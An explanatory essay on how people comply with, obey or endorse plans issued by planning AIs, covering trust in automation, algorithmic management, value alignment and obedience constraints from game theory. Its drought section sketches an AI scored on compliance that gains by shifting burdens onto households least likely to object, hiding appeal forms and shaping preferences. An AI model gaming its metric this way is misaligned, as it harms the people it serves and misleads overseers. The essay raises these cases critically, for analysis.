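# Whether people follow and endorse plans set by powerful AI systems

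## What it means to follow or endorse an AI's plan

Some AI systems assign actions to people as well as answering their questions. A plan is a set of actions that an AI assigns to several people, or to one person over time, in pursuit of a goal. The planning AI is the system that draws up and issues the plan. Such a plan fails if people do something else, so anyone judging one needs to know whether people will do their parts and whether they think they ought to. One occurs without the other more often than phrases such as "go along with it" suggest.

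Suppose a fire starts on the fourth floor of an office building with two stairwells. An AI reads the smoke detectors and the counters on the doors, works out how many people each stairwell can carry, and sends instructions to loudspeakers and phones. It tells the fifth floor to leave immediately by the north stairs. It tells the sixth floor to wait two minutes and then take the south stairs, because the exits at the bottom would jam if both floors arrived together.

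Following an AI's plan is different from endorsing it. Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of evacuating its office, and the system tells some employees to wait before leaving. An accountant follows the plan even though she thinks waiting is foolish, because she does what those in charge tell her. The man at the next desk endorses the plan, having gone through the system's reasoning at a drill and found it sound, but he runs because his daughter is in the nursery on the second floor. An intern follows an arrow on his phone without any view of the plan.

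Complying with an AI's plan means doing what the plan says, for whatever reason. Even a visitor in headphones who hears no instructions complies if they happen to take the right stairs at the right moment. Some people who follow a plan would have done the same without it, so a compliance rate means little unless we know how many such people there are.

Obedience is narrower than compliance, because people obey only when they comply because they take the issuer to have authority. Only the accountant obeys in this sense. Experimenters try to isolate obedience by removing the other reasons to comply. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) used a rule, attributed to ChatGPT or to a person, that cost people money to follow and harmed nobody when they broke it. Even then, it is hard to tell whether people are deferring to the issuer or to rules as such. *Why people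 follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) describes the importance of intrinsic respect for rules as particularly controversial.

The accountant obeys because she sees the issuer as legitimate, meaning that she believes it has the right to direct people. People endorse a plan when they judge, on reflection and with the relevant facts, that people ought to follow it. Since legitimacy concerns the issuer rather than the plan, the accountant can accept the issuer's right to direct her without endorsing its plan, much as a voter pays a tax that she voted against. The father endorses the plan but does not comply with it. The intern might well say that he agreed if someone asked him on the pavement, but this would not be endorsement, because he has not reflected and does not have the facts. Nobody has time to reflect or gather facts during a fire, so people can endorse an evacuation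 plan only beforehand or afterwards. People may also endorse a standing arrangement ("in a fire, do what the system tells you") without having seen the plan it will produce. That is a real judgement, though weaker evidence about any particular plan.

The terms "trust" and "reliance" come from research on autopilots and factory controls. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour. They link the two using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Either can occur without the other. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, and a person with no other source of information may rely on a system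 she distrusts. In the burning building, the intern relies heavily on the arrow because he follows it instead of looking for himself. The accountant, who waits but watches the corridor for smoke, complies just as fully but relies much less.

In 1995, the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman gave a rival definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. *Trust Us*, a paper that sets out a simple model of trust in AI, includes both. In its model, a person weighs trust as an attitude against the risk she perceives, and the result is trust as an intention. So she may follow the AI's route in a fire drill but balk at it in a real fire, even if her opinion of the system hasn't changed.

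Lee and See's definition also specifies that the goals are the person's own. This matters a good deal for plans because they coordinate many people, and the best plan for the building may give the sixth floor a slower way out. The accountant could therefore be certain that the AI's predictions are accurate and still doubt that it will help *her*.

### What "imposed" can mean

An AI system can carry out a plan for people on the sixth floor to use the south stairs in several ways. It can advise them to take that route and leave the choice to them. It can make the route the default by showing it on their phone maps, so that anyone who wants another has to look for it. The employer can back the instruction with pay or a penalty, such as a disciplinary note for those who ignore it. Or the system can lock the north door, so that people can't in practice opt out of the plan, whatever their formal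 rights.

The harder it is to refuse a plan, the less compliance shows about what people think of it. Suppose half the people in a building endorse an AI's plan for which route to take. If the route is only advice, perhaps 90% of those who endorse it follow, along with 30% of the rest, who do so out of habit or politeness. In that case, 75% of followers endorse the plan. If there is a penalty for refusing, the shares who follow might rise to 98% and 85%, and only about 54% of followers would endorse it. If the route is a default, the result will usually fall somewhere between these two, since a default moves people who are indifferent or in a hurry but rarely anyone with a strong objection. If locked doors leave no other route, everybody follows, and the number of followers shows nothing about anybody's judgement. The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds wherever pressure raises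 compliance proportionally more among dissenters than among supporters, as one would expect it to. A person who refuses despite a penalty, however, probably objects quite strongly.

How far someone is imposing an instruction depends on the sanction for refusing it, and the wording is a poor guide. "Please take the south stairs" may be advice from one employer and a condition of employment from another. Wording can also change whether people accept an instruction without changing what happens if they refuse. Lee and See cite experiments in which software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant users, while more tentative software appealed to submissive ones. Sanctions vary even within one kind of work. Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working conditions, reported in February 2026 that about a third of people who work through online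 platforms faced no sanctions tied to performance, while more than 40% worked under warning systems. If both groups carried out every task an algorithm gave them, the same compliance rate would mean different things.

### Too much reliance and too little

Whether people *should* rely on a machine depends on how good it is in the given case. Much of the later vocabulary comes from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, who called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect or underuse of it "disuse". Lee and See give examples of both. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In an example of disuse, paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost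 much of the benefit.

Disuse can be a sensible response to a badly tuned machine. Parasuraman and Riley found that it often results from false alarms, which are common when designers ignore how rare the danger is. If a building has a fire on one day in ten thousand, and its detector catches 99% of fires but gives a false alarm on 1% of days without one, only about one alarm in a hundred is real. Staff who have learnt to ignore the alarm are right nearly every time, but they may die when there is a fire. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects human performance, and they noted that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

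Misuse and disuse are failures in particular cases, whereas automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies in people. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary information, even when that information is correct. The intern has it if he can see smoke under a door and goes through because the arrow points that way. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. Staff who ignore a detector after ninety-nine false alarms would probably ignore a colleague with the same record, so theirs is disuse without aversion. Misuse can also happen without automation bias, when a crew has stopped looking and no contrary information reaches it.

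*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) summarised evidence that human operators often trust automation too much and often trust it too little. The same person can do both, depending on the task. An accountant may accept a payroll program's total even when the payslip in her hand contradicts it, yet reject a hiring suggestion from the same firm's software that she would accept from a colleague. Her experience of the two programs differs, and so does her confidence that she could do each job better herself.

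The same result can also arise without any difference in attitude. Lee and See separate the calibration of trust, which is how well its level matches what the automation can do, from its resolution, which is how finely it varies between good and bad performance. Suppose the accountant trusts the evacuation system moderately in everything, but it is excellent at locating smoke and poor at predicting where a crowd will go. Her trust is too low for the first task and too high for the second. For trust to be calibrated in the sense that matters for following a plan, it has to rise and fall with the AI's reliability in the case at hand, not just be right on average.

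### How far AI systems direct people in 2026

Suri and colleagues write that AI-driven systems are moving rapidly from supporting decisions to directing human behaviour. The largest surveys are only indirect evidence of this, because they ask about software of any kind. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* covers more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firms had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40% in Japan. The OECD attributes the high totals to its broad definition, which includes tools that don't use AI. Employees report much lower figures. In Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), which uses survey data from 2024, 18% of EU employees said a computer program allocates their tasks,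 10% that it sets their working hours and 19% that it monitors their performance. The gap probably exists partly because a firm can own a scheduling tool that affects few of its staff, so employees' answers are the better guide to who receives instructions from a machine.

There are few cases of a general-purpose AI managing people. The best known is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that the AI research startup Andon Labs opened in March 2026. Andon Labs put an agent called Luna, a version of Anthropic's model Claude, in charge of the shop. Luna hired two full-time workers and in July dismissed one, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts (Perrigo 2026, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, Time).

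People helped bring about the dismissal. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. According to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026), Luna first recommended a formal warning. It proposed dismissal only after a member of staff asked whether the worker was "really the right fit", which the company's chief executive admitted was a leading question. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* adds that people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay (Fortune, June 2026). Luna gives the instructions, but the company has the power to penalize workers who ignore them, so a worker who does what Luna asks may be obeying the company. One worker who stayed on complies for a reason unrelated to endorsement. Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks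 employee at San Francisco retail store* quotes him on having an AI boss, "It's nauseating, but I'm here because I need work."

AI agents can also hire people for single tasks. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines RentAHuman, a marketplace for such hiring that opened in February 2026. Within two weeks it had 539,000 registered workers by its own count, though they had not necessarily done any tasks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of the literature through August, describes delegation from agents to humans as an emerging pattern, not yet a settled practice. It reports that 99 of 303 paid task offers on one marketplace came through channels built for software. AI agents may have posted only some of those 99, since ordinary scripts can also use some of these channels.

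### The questions, in order

Someone who has to judge a planning AI faces six questions. Their order matters, because each answer changes how to read the next.

1. Do people have reason to follow? Given what the AI has told her, the accountant either does at least as well by waiting as by leaving or she does not. If she does not, high compliance is a warning sign and refusal is good sense.
2. Do they follow? The count needs a comparison with what they would have done without the plan, and a note of what refusing would have cost them.
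3. Do they follow when they should not? People who take the south stairs when the stairs are clear may be trusting well or trusting blindly. The difference appears only when the AI is wrong, which is why researchers have staged emergencies with robots as guides.
4. Do they endorse the plan? This means asking people who have had time and the facts, including the ones who ran.
5. Who produced the endorsement? The AI that draws up a plan is often the one that explains it. If the sixth floor agrees to wait because the AI described the crush on the stairs and left out how fast smoke rises, their agreement is partly the AI's own work. It is then unclear whether the AI has fitted its plan to the people or the people to its plan, and "alignment" can mean either.
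6. Could they have refused? A plan that was good on Monday may be a bad one by Friday, when the fire is on the sixth floor and the instruction is still to wait. What protects people then is a north door that opens, and somebody willing to use it.

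## Whether the AI or the people should change when they disagree

A town of 10,000 households is in a drought. Its reservoir holds 360 million litres, each household uses 400 litres a day, and forecasters expect no rain for 120 days. At that rate the water will run out after 90 days. The water company asks an AI for a rationing plan, and the AI tells every household to keep to 300 litres a day, which would make the water last all 120 days. Four thousand households ignore the cap.

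The company can have the AI revise the plan or try to change the households. Researchers use the word "alignment" for both. Aligning an AI means making it pursue what people value, while aligning people means changing what they know, expect or do so that they fit better with the AI. If the company fines households until they keep to the cap, it has changed the households, not the AI, so a rise in compliance doesn't show that the AI now serves them better.

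### Making the AI pursue what people value

"What people value" can mean several things, and an AI that serves one of them may fail another. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things an AI could be aligned with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values.

An AI that aligns with instructions does what someone tells it to do. If the manager of the water company tells it to keep the reservoir from running dry, it could shut off the mains. An AI that aligns with expressed intentions works out what the manager meant and keeps the water on. Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on closing the gap between instructions and intentions, but he points out that intentions can also be misinformed or harmful. For example, the manager may intend to exempt a golf course from water restrictions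 because he plays there.

Revealed preferences are those that a person's behaviour shows. The town's water meters, for example, would show how much people like green lawns. Gabriel raises several objections to using such data. Many different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour, and everyday choices are weak evidence of what people want in emergencies, which are rare. People also choose things that harm them, and some want to restrict or hurt others. He also cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people may learn to want less when they have had little.

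Those objections also apply to compliance, because compliance is a kind of behaviour. If the taps on the hill have run weakly for years, residents may keep to the cap without complaint because they stopped expecting more water long ago. An AI would then be wrong to infer from their compliance that they prefer the plan.

An AI could be aligned with people's informed preferences, meaning what they would want if they were rational and had the facts. This would deal with the household that waters its lawn because it hasn't seen the forecast, but not with a man who knows the forecast, reasons well and wants his neighbour's garden to die. An AI could instead serve people's interests, meaning what is objectively good for them, such as health and shelter. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about these than about which goals are rational. But knowing everyone's interests doesn't settle how to weigh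 one person's against another's, or whether to count those of future residents and the fish below the dam.

The last target is values, meaning that the AI does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. Gabriel favours this target because moral principles can combine the other targets, for example by letting people direct the AI as they like so long as nobody else comes to harm. Choosing this target leaves open which principles to use and who should choose them. He proposes looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, instead of trying to find the one true moral theory and build it into machines. Otherwise some people would impose their views on the rest.

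Gabriel also doubts that engineers can build the AI first and pick its values later. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by maximising a numerical reward, which makes it structurally similar to utilitarianism and a poor fit for individual rights. In the drought, cutting off 2,500 households saves a million litres a day, the same as the 300-litre cap. An AI rewarded only for total litres saved has no reason to prefer the cap. Gabriel sets out his six targets mainly for one person with one AI, where this problem doesn't come up, but it does come up in a plan for a whole town.

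The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses a narrower idea, intent alignment, which he described on the podcast AXRP (2021) as the property that an AI is trying to do what you want it to do. An intent-aligned AI can still make mistakes. For example, the rationing AI might be trying to share the water as the town wants, but have no data on household size and so give a family of seven the same 300 litres as a man who lives alone. Better data would fix that mistake without any change in the AI's aims, but if an AI had the wrong aims, better data would only help it pursue them.

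This narrow definition of intent alignment has drawbacks. The "you" in it has to refer to somebody, which is easy to forget, and an AI may be trying to do what the water company wants while the town wants something else. The definition also leaves out much of the work of protecting people's values. A well-meaning AI could talk the town into a bad idea with a persuasive but wrong argument while remaining intent-aligned.

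Some designs make the AI uncertain about its goal. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) describes cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a 2016 proposal that treats the human and the AI as partners in a game where the AI is unsure what the human wants. Such an AI shouldn't just follow commands literally. It also has a reason to learn from refusals, so it would treat 4,000 households over the cap as evidence about what the town wants, rather than only as an obstacle, as an AI certain of its goal would.

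### Making people fit the AI

Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that AI systems should adapt to human values and that people should also adapt to AI. They call the second process aligning humans with AI, which means supporting people's cognitive, behavioural and societal adaptation. Cognitive adaptation includes learning how an AI works, spotting its errors and biases, and adjusting one's trust to its track record. Behavioural adaptation covers learning to work with AI or delegate to it, and societal adaptation covers how workplaces, norms and laws respond.

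For Shen and colleagues, aligning humans with AI includes auditing an AI after its release and training people to notice a risky strategy and step in. They don't use the phrase to mean obedience. By their definition, a resident who learns to read the AI's forecast, finds a mistake in it and ignores the cap has adapted well to the AI.

Their framework comes from a literature review of 411 papers, selected from 34,213 papers from January 2019 to January 2024 in fields such as human-computer interaction, language processing and machine learning. They found large gaps in research on long-term interaction, modelling human values and mutual understanding. They also found little work on teaching people the general skills they need to use and criticise AI.

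The review has gaps that matter for plans set by AI. Most of the collaboration studies it covers assumed that the AI was an assistant, less capable than its user, whereas a planning AI gives the instructions and may know more than the people who receive them. The papers also predate the AI agents of 2026 that hire and dismiss staff, and they come mostly from computing, though the team acknowledges that psychology and the social study of technology are also relevant. The framework describes how each side can adapt, but it gives no rule for deciding who should give way when the AI and the people want different things.

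### Compliance with an aligned or a misaligned AI

Whether the AI or the people should change depends partly on whether the AI is aligned. Suppose 300 litres a day is enough for a typical household and 150 is not. An aligned AI sets the cap at 300. A misaligned AI pursues only the score the company gave it, which is the amount of water left in the reservoir when the rain comes. It therefore sets the cap at 150. Households that ignore the cap keep using 400 in either case.

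| | All 10,000 households comply | 4,000 households ignore the cap |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned AI, 300 litres** | The water lasts until the rain on day 120 | The water runs out on day 106 |
| **Misaligned AI, 150 litres** | Every household goes short, and the reservoir is still half full when the rain comes | 6,000 households go short, and the reservoir is still one-sixth full |

Full compliance adds two weeks of water under the aligned AI. Under the misaligned AI, it means four months of hardship for a reserve the town didn't need, and households that refuse don't harm the others. But their refusal doesn't give the town a good plan. If all 10,000 households ignored the 150-litre cap, the water would run out on day 90, as it would have with no plan.

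Two other cases don't fit in the table. The family of seven has good reason to exceed its cap even though the AI is aligned. A misaligned AI can also issue a good plan for a while. Early in a severe drought, an AI that cares only about the reservoir might choose the same 300-litre cap as an aligned one, and people would do well to follow it. The two plans differ later, perhaps when the drought eases and the misaligned AI keeps the cap in place, and by then people may be in the habit of complying.

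The company cannot tell from its meters which row of the table applies. If 98% of households keep to their caps, the plan could be a great success, or it could be leaving many people short of water needlessly. To find out, the company has to look at how the plan affects people and ask those who refuse to follow it why they refuse.

### Diagnosing a refusal

A household may be over the cap because someone there lacks facts, rejects the goal, bears an unfair share of the burden or distrusts whoever set it. Each reason calls for a different response. The simplest way to tell them apart is to change one thing at a time and see whether the household then complies.

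The AI should first give people the facts, since that is easy to do. A woman who thinks the reservoir is nearly full needs a better explanation that includes the water level, the forecast and whatever counts against the plan. If she then keeps to the cap, the earlier explanation was at fault. If she understands the new one and still refuses, sending it again only puts pressure on her. She may also know something that the AI doesn't. In the case of the mother of the family of seven, the plan should change because she already has the facts about the reservoir and the AI is missing one about her house.

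Another resident accepts the forecast but rejects the goal. He would rather let the orchards have the water now and pay for tankers in the last fortnight. Facts can't settle this, because he disputes what the plan is for. Whoever has the right to set the goal, probably the town council, should reconsider it. If he persuades them, the AI should draw up a new plan. If he doesn't, the town can fairly ask him to comply, but it can't claim that he endorses the plan.

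A market gardener may share the goal of a water-saving plan and believe its forecast, but still refuse to follow it because she would lose her crop while an office worker would lose only a long shower. Asking whether she would accept the same total saving if the loss were spread evenly can test whether this is her reason. Compensation is the right remedy for her, since her loss is mostly money. A man who runs a dialysis machine at home needs the water itself, so the plan should exempt him rather than compensate him.

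Distrust of the issuer is the hardest to deal with, because it may be justified. If the company denied last summer that its pipes were leaking when they were, a resident has good reason to doubt its figures. The company should publish its readings and let outsiders check them. But if the company's record is good and the resident would accept the same plan from the council's engineer, he probably has some algorithm aversion and should change his habits. He could compare the AI's past forecasts with what happened, which would also let him find out whether his distrust was justified.

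Other people agree with the plan but still don't follow it. A man who supports every part of a plan to save water may fill his swimming pool because he expects everyone else to use less. Explaining the plan to him won't help, because he already agrees with it. The plan needs to give him a reason to do his part.

People often have more than one reason for refusing a plan, and they may give an interviewer whichever is easiest to say. A company or its AI has an incentive to conclude that they lack the facts, because it then only has to send them more information. Someone with no stake in the plan should therefore check that conclusion, particularly when the same people still refuse after receiving the information.

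### The case for changing people, and the case against

Some plans work only if everybody follows the same rule, and it hardly matters which rule. If the whole town waters its vegetables at once, the pressure in the pipes drops, so the AI assigns odd-numbered houses to one day and even-numbered houses to the next. A resident who prefers Tuesdays loses almost nothing by switching to Wednesdays, whereas everyone would be worse off if the AI tried to give each resident their favourite day.

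Public health gives a stronger reason for people to change, because one person's refusal can harm others. When water pressure falls, dirty water can seep into the pipes, and the town may have to ask everyone to boil their drinking water. Someone who ignores the notice may catch an infection and pass it on. People also follow these notices better if they have learnt beforehand what they mean, so it is better to start changing habits before an emergency.

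People can also be wrong about an AI's advice. Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, criticise the usual practice of training AI on human feedback for assuming that human preferences are stable and close to the best possible. They cite moves that the Go program AlphaGo made against the champion Lee Sedol, which grandmasters first dismissed as errors and later admired. A program that had deferred to the grandmasters would have played worse. This is a good example, but Go players agree on what counts as winning, and the end of the game shows who won. The town's residents have no such agreed measure for choosing between orchards and lawns, so an AI can't prove one side right, though it can show them what they would give up with each choice.

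But someone has to do the work of adapting. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) discusses the "repair burden distribution", meaning who does the work of noticing and correcting misalignment. In the drought example, the AI made the error, but the family of seven must find the appeal form, prove how many they are and wait for a reply, all while living on 43 litres each. The company could have corrected the household data once, instead of leaving each large family to discover the error separately.

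The more serious objection is that a system scored on compliance can succeed by weakening resistance. Suppose that half the households live on the hill, where 95% comply with a cap, and half live by the river, where 60% do. The company scores the AI on the share of households that keep to the plan. With the same 300-litre cap for all, the score is 77.5%. The AI then removes the cap for river households and lowers it to 200 litres for hill households. Households without a cap count as complying, so if people on the hill comply as before, the score rises to 97.5%. The new plan also saves more water, 950,000 litres a day instead of 775,000. It does this by putting the whole burden on the people least likely to object, some of whom are used to weak taps.

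The AI hasn't persuaded anyone in that example. It could go further by hiding the appeal form, or it could change what people want. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) notes that training methods that treat preferences as fixed may reward an AI for shaping those preferences in ways people wouldn't endorse.

People's standards can shift without any such design. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls it "epistemic drift" when people gradually adopt a machine's criteria and become worse at judging its recommendations. After a year of monthly letters praising households under the cap, residents may start to think that staying under the cap is the goal, and stop asking whether everyone has enough to drink. The same paper warns that keeping humans in the loop doesn't guarantee alignment, because they may miss the AI's biases or reinforce them. According to *A Co-Evolutionary Theory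 of Human-AI Coexistence*, even a partially aligned model can make decisions worse if people habitually trust it too much.

Both sides have a point, and much of their disagreement goes away once we distinguish between the kinds of change asked of people. Teaching residents to read a forecast makes them more likely to follow a good plan and reject a bad one, while fines make them more likely to follow either. A town may still need fines, at least for the man with the swimming pool, but fines protect the town only if the plan is good, whereas the lessons are useful either way. The case for changing people is therefore strongest for their skills and conventions, and much weaker for their goals, since the plan is supposed to serve those goals.

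### Where recent work places mutual adaptation

Several recent papers treat alignment as something that people and AI systems keep working at, whereas older work treated it as a property that engineers install. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that many gave shallow definitions or none. They propose defining value alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents, one that has to balance the conflicting demands of different groups. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) proposes that developers optimise whole interactions, in which human and model behaviour evolve together, rather than single responses.

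This work offers little experimental evidence that mutual adaptation benefits people. Li and Song report the most striking figures. In their main task, an AI must cross an eight-by-eight grid full of obstacles while seeing only the nine squares around it. A partner sees the whole map and sends short messages. The pair reached the goal in 85.5% of attempts when both sides could adapt, compared with 70.3% when only the AI could.

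The partner in that task was a neural network standing in for a human, so the result shows that two programs can learn to communicate. The version without mutual adaptation also lacked other parts of the system, such as an instructor that gave guidance, and their absence may explain some of the gap. Finally, both partners earned the same reward for reaching the same square, so the task allowed for misunderstandings but not for the conflicting goals in the example of the town and its orchards.

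Li and Song set a budget for how far each partner's behaviour may move from where it started, and training penalises any excess. This budget would be worth keeping in a study with real people, because the designers would at least have to measure how much they were changing the participants. It would not distinguish good changes from bad ones, since learning to read a forecast might use up as much of the budget as learning to stop complaining.

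Other recent work tries to draw that distinction. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a 2026 workshop, calls for people to be able to critique and recalibrate AI systems as well as evolve alongside them. *SPEAR* (2026) argues more explicitly that human adaptation isn't alignment in itself, and that people's expectations and reliance should match what the system can do. More trust, less checking and wider delegation may each be a mistake. In one example, a traveller tells an agent to book any flight under $400 without asking. That may be sensible until her budget changes or the agent starts choosing flights with two connections.

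*SPEAR* therefore also calls for such choices to stay open to revision, and for researchers to study over time whether they do. In the town, a household might let the AI run its garden taps until the drought ends. A researcher returning a year later would want to know whether the household had taken back control of the taps, and whether anyone there still knew how.

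## Working out whether a plan gives people reason to follow it

The man who supports a water-saving plan but fills his swimming pool anyway has worked out that his neighbours will save enough water without him. A planner can make the same kind of calculation before issuing a plan. For each person, the planner compares what that person would get by following their instruction with what they would get by doing something else, given what they will believe after hearing it. If the person would do better by ignoring the instruction, the planner should expect them to ignore it.

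### Instructions that nobody gains by ignoring

Suppose two drivers reach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each must decide whether to wait or go. If one goes while the other waits, the one who goes scores 7 and the one who waits scores 2. If both wait, one soon waves the other across, and each scores 6. If both go, they crash and each scores 0. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, uses these scores, though not the bridge, to illustrate what he calls a correlated equilibrium.

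An AI that watches the bridge picks one of three outcomes at random, with equal probability: both drivers wait, only the eastern driver goes, or only the western driver goes. It tells each driver what to do, but not what it told the other. If it tells the eastern driver to go, she knows that the western driver is waiting, so she scores 7 by going and would score 6 by waiting. If it tells her to wait, he is as likely to be going as waiting, so she averages 4 by waiting and would average 3.5 by going. Either way, she does best to follow her instruction, and the same is true for him. This makes the plan a correlated equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from their instruction, given what they can infer from it, as long as the others follow theirs.

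Each driver averages 5 under this plan. Without the AI, one driver could always give way and score 2, or both could choose at random, each waiting two-thirds of the time, and average about 4.7. The AI could raise the average to 5.25 by telling both drivers to wait in half of all cases. If it did so more often, a driver told to wait would go instead, because she would be confident enough that the other was waiting too.

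The plan works only if neither driver knows what the AI told the other this time. If the eastern driver learned that both of them had heard "wait", she would go, and score 7 instead of 6. This is awkward for anyone who wants people to know the relevant facts when they endorse a plan, because some plans give people reason to follow only while they lack some of those facts. But the drivers can know everything else about how the AI chooses, including the odds, and still have reason to follow.

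Some plans give people no reason to follow them, whatever information the AI withholds. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Aumann uses, two players score 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 6 and the cooperator scores 0. An AI could toss a coin each time to decide which player defects, and both would average 3. But the player told to cooperate scores 0 and could have scored 1 by defecting. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does, so an instruction to cooperate never gives a player a reason to obey.

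### Myerson's mediator

The AI at the bridge doesn't need to learn anything from the drivers. But most plans for people depend on facts that only they know, such as who can work on Saturday or whose knee is bad, and people may lie about them. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) imagines a trustworthy mediator who hears from each person in confidence and then privately recommends an action to each. He calls a plan incentive compatible if it is an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly and to obey.

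A plan can look fair and still reward lying. In one of Myerson's examples, an object is worth either $0 or $80 to its seller and either $100 or $20 to the only buyer, with all combinations equally likely. A mediator recommends a sale whenever the buyer reports a higher value than the seller, at a price halfway between the two reports. If the buyer is honest, a seller who values the object at $0 makes $30 on average by reporting that truthfully, because he sells for either $10 or $50. If he instead reports $80, he sells only half the time, but for $90, and makes $45 on average.

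To give traders a reason to be honest, the mediator has to forgo some worthwhile sales. In the best plan Myerson finds among those that treat the two sides alike, the mediator recommends a sale only five times in six when one trader is eager and the other reluctant, and sets the price that is best for the eager one. An eager trader then makes $33.33 on average whether he lies or not. As a result, one meeting in twelve ends without a sale that would have benefited both people. The plan also depends on confidentiality. If an eager seller learned before reporting that the buyer was eager too, he could expect $67 by lying and only $50 by telling the truth.

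Myerson's general result, from *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems* (1982), is that a mediator loses nothing by considering only incentive-compatible plans. Suppose that hospital staff exaggerate their childcare needs to get better shifts and then ignore part of the rota. If everyone is doing the best they can given what the others do, a mediator can reach the same outcome with staff reporting their needs truthfully. It asks for their true needs, works out how each person would have exaggerated and which shifts they would have ignored, and assigns the shifts that people would have ended up working. Nobody can gain by lying to this mediator, because they could then have gained by telling a different lie under the old rota, where we assumed they were already doing the best they could.

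A planning AI can therefore limit its search to plans that people will obey without missing a better one. If the best of these is poor, no mixture of maps, hints and alerts will improve on it unless the AI also changes what people can do or what they get for doing it. The result shows only that honesty and obedience are an equilibrium, and there may be others. At the bridge, a driver who expects the other driver to ignore the AI may have good reason to ignore it too.

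If the AI can check people's circumstances itself, for example from door counters or phone locations, it doesn't have to give them a reason to be honest. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) explains that only the obedience requirement then remains.

### The obedience constraint

The obedience constraint is the condition that each person, given what the AI has told her, does at least as well by following her instruction as by doing anything else. For one person it looks like this:

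**Σ μ(ω) × π(a, b | ω) × [u(a, b, ω) − u(a′, b, ω)] ≥ 0**

- ω is a possible state of the world, such as "there is snow on the pass".
- μ(ω) is the probability that she gives to that state before she hears from the AI.
- a is the action that the AI tells her to take, and b is the list of actions that it tells everyone else to take.
- π(a, b | ω) is the probability that the AI gives those instructions when the state is ω.
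- u(a, b, ω) is how well she does if she follows her instruction and the others follow theirs.
- a′ is something else that she could do, and u(a′, b, ω) is how well she does if she does that instead.
- Σ means adding up the results for every state ω and every list b.

The condition has to hold for every person, every instruction she might receive and every alternative she has. The square brackets contain what she gains by obeying in one case. The terms before them weight each case by the probability that she is in it and receives this instruction, so the formula accounts for what she learns from the instruction.

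At the bridge there is only one state, so μ is 1. The instruction to wait covers two cases, one where the other driver waits and one where he goes, each with a probability of one-third. The sum is ⅓ × (6 − 7) + ⅓ × (2 − 0) = ⅓, so the driver has reason to wait. If the AI never gives a particular instruction, every π for it is zero and the constraint holds, as *Information design in Bayesian routing games* (2023) points out. A planner can therefore always fix a failed constraint by dropping the instruction, though this may ruin the plan.

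The formula applies to people who decide whether to follow the plan after hearing their instructions. *Axiomatic Approach to Solutions of Games* (2014) distinguishes this from deciding in advance whether to follow whatever the AI says. With two options, the test is the same in both cases, because someone who would always go departs from the plan only when the AI tells her to wait. With three or more options, people are easier to persuade in advance, because the plan only has to be better for them than each fixed choice they could make instead. But they may still want to back out once they hear their instructions.

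### A plan that drivers have reason to disobey

Suppose a town has two roads to its business district. The ring road always takes an hour. The tunnel takes x hours when a share x of the traffic uses it, so half an hour if half the drivers use it and an hour if all do. The tunnel is never slower than the ring road, so everyone takes it and spends an hour getting to work.

If a share x of drivers uses the tunnel, the average journey takes x² + (1 − x) hours. This average is lowest, at 0.75 hours, when x is a half. Traffic researchers call the ratio between total travel time at the worst equilibrium and at the best split the price of anarchy. Here it is 1 divided by 0.75, or about 1.33. To bring the average down to 0.75 hours, an AI could pick half the drivers at random each morning and tell them to take the ring road.

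Those drivers spend an hour on the road and could get to work in half an hour through the tunnel, so the plan fails the obedience constraint. The AI can't fix this by rewording its instructions or withholding the others, because drivers know that the tunnel is faster unless everyone is in it. Public spirit would remove a driver's reason to switch only if she cared about strangers' time as much as her own, because switching saves her half an hour and adds a total of half an hour to the other tunnel users' trips.

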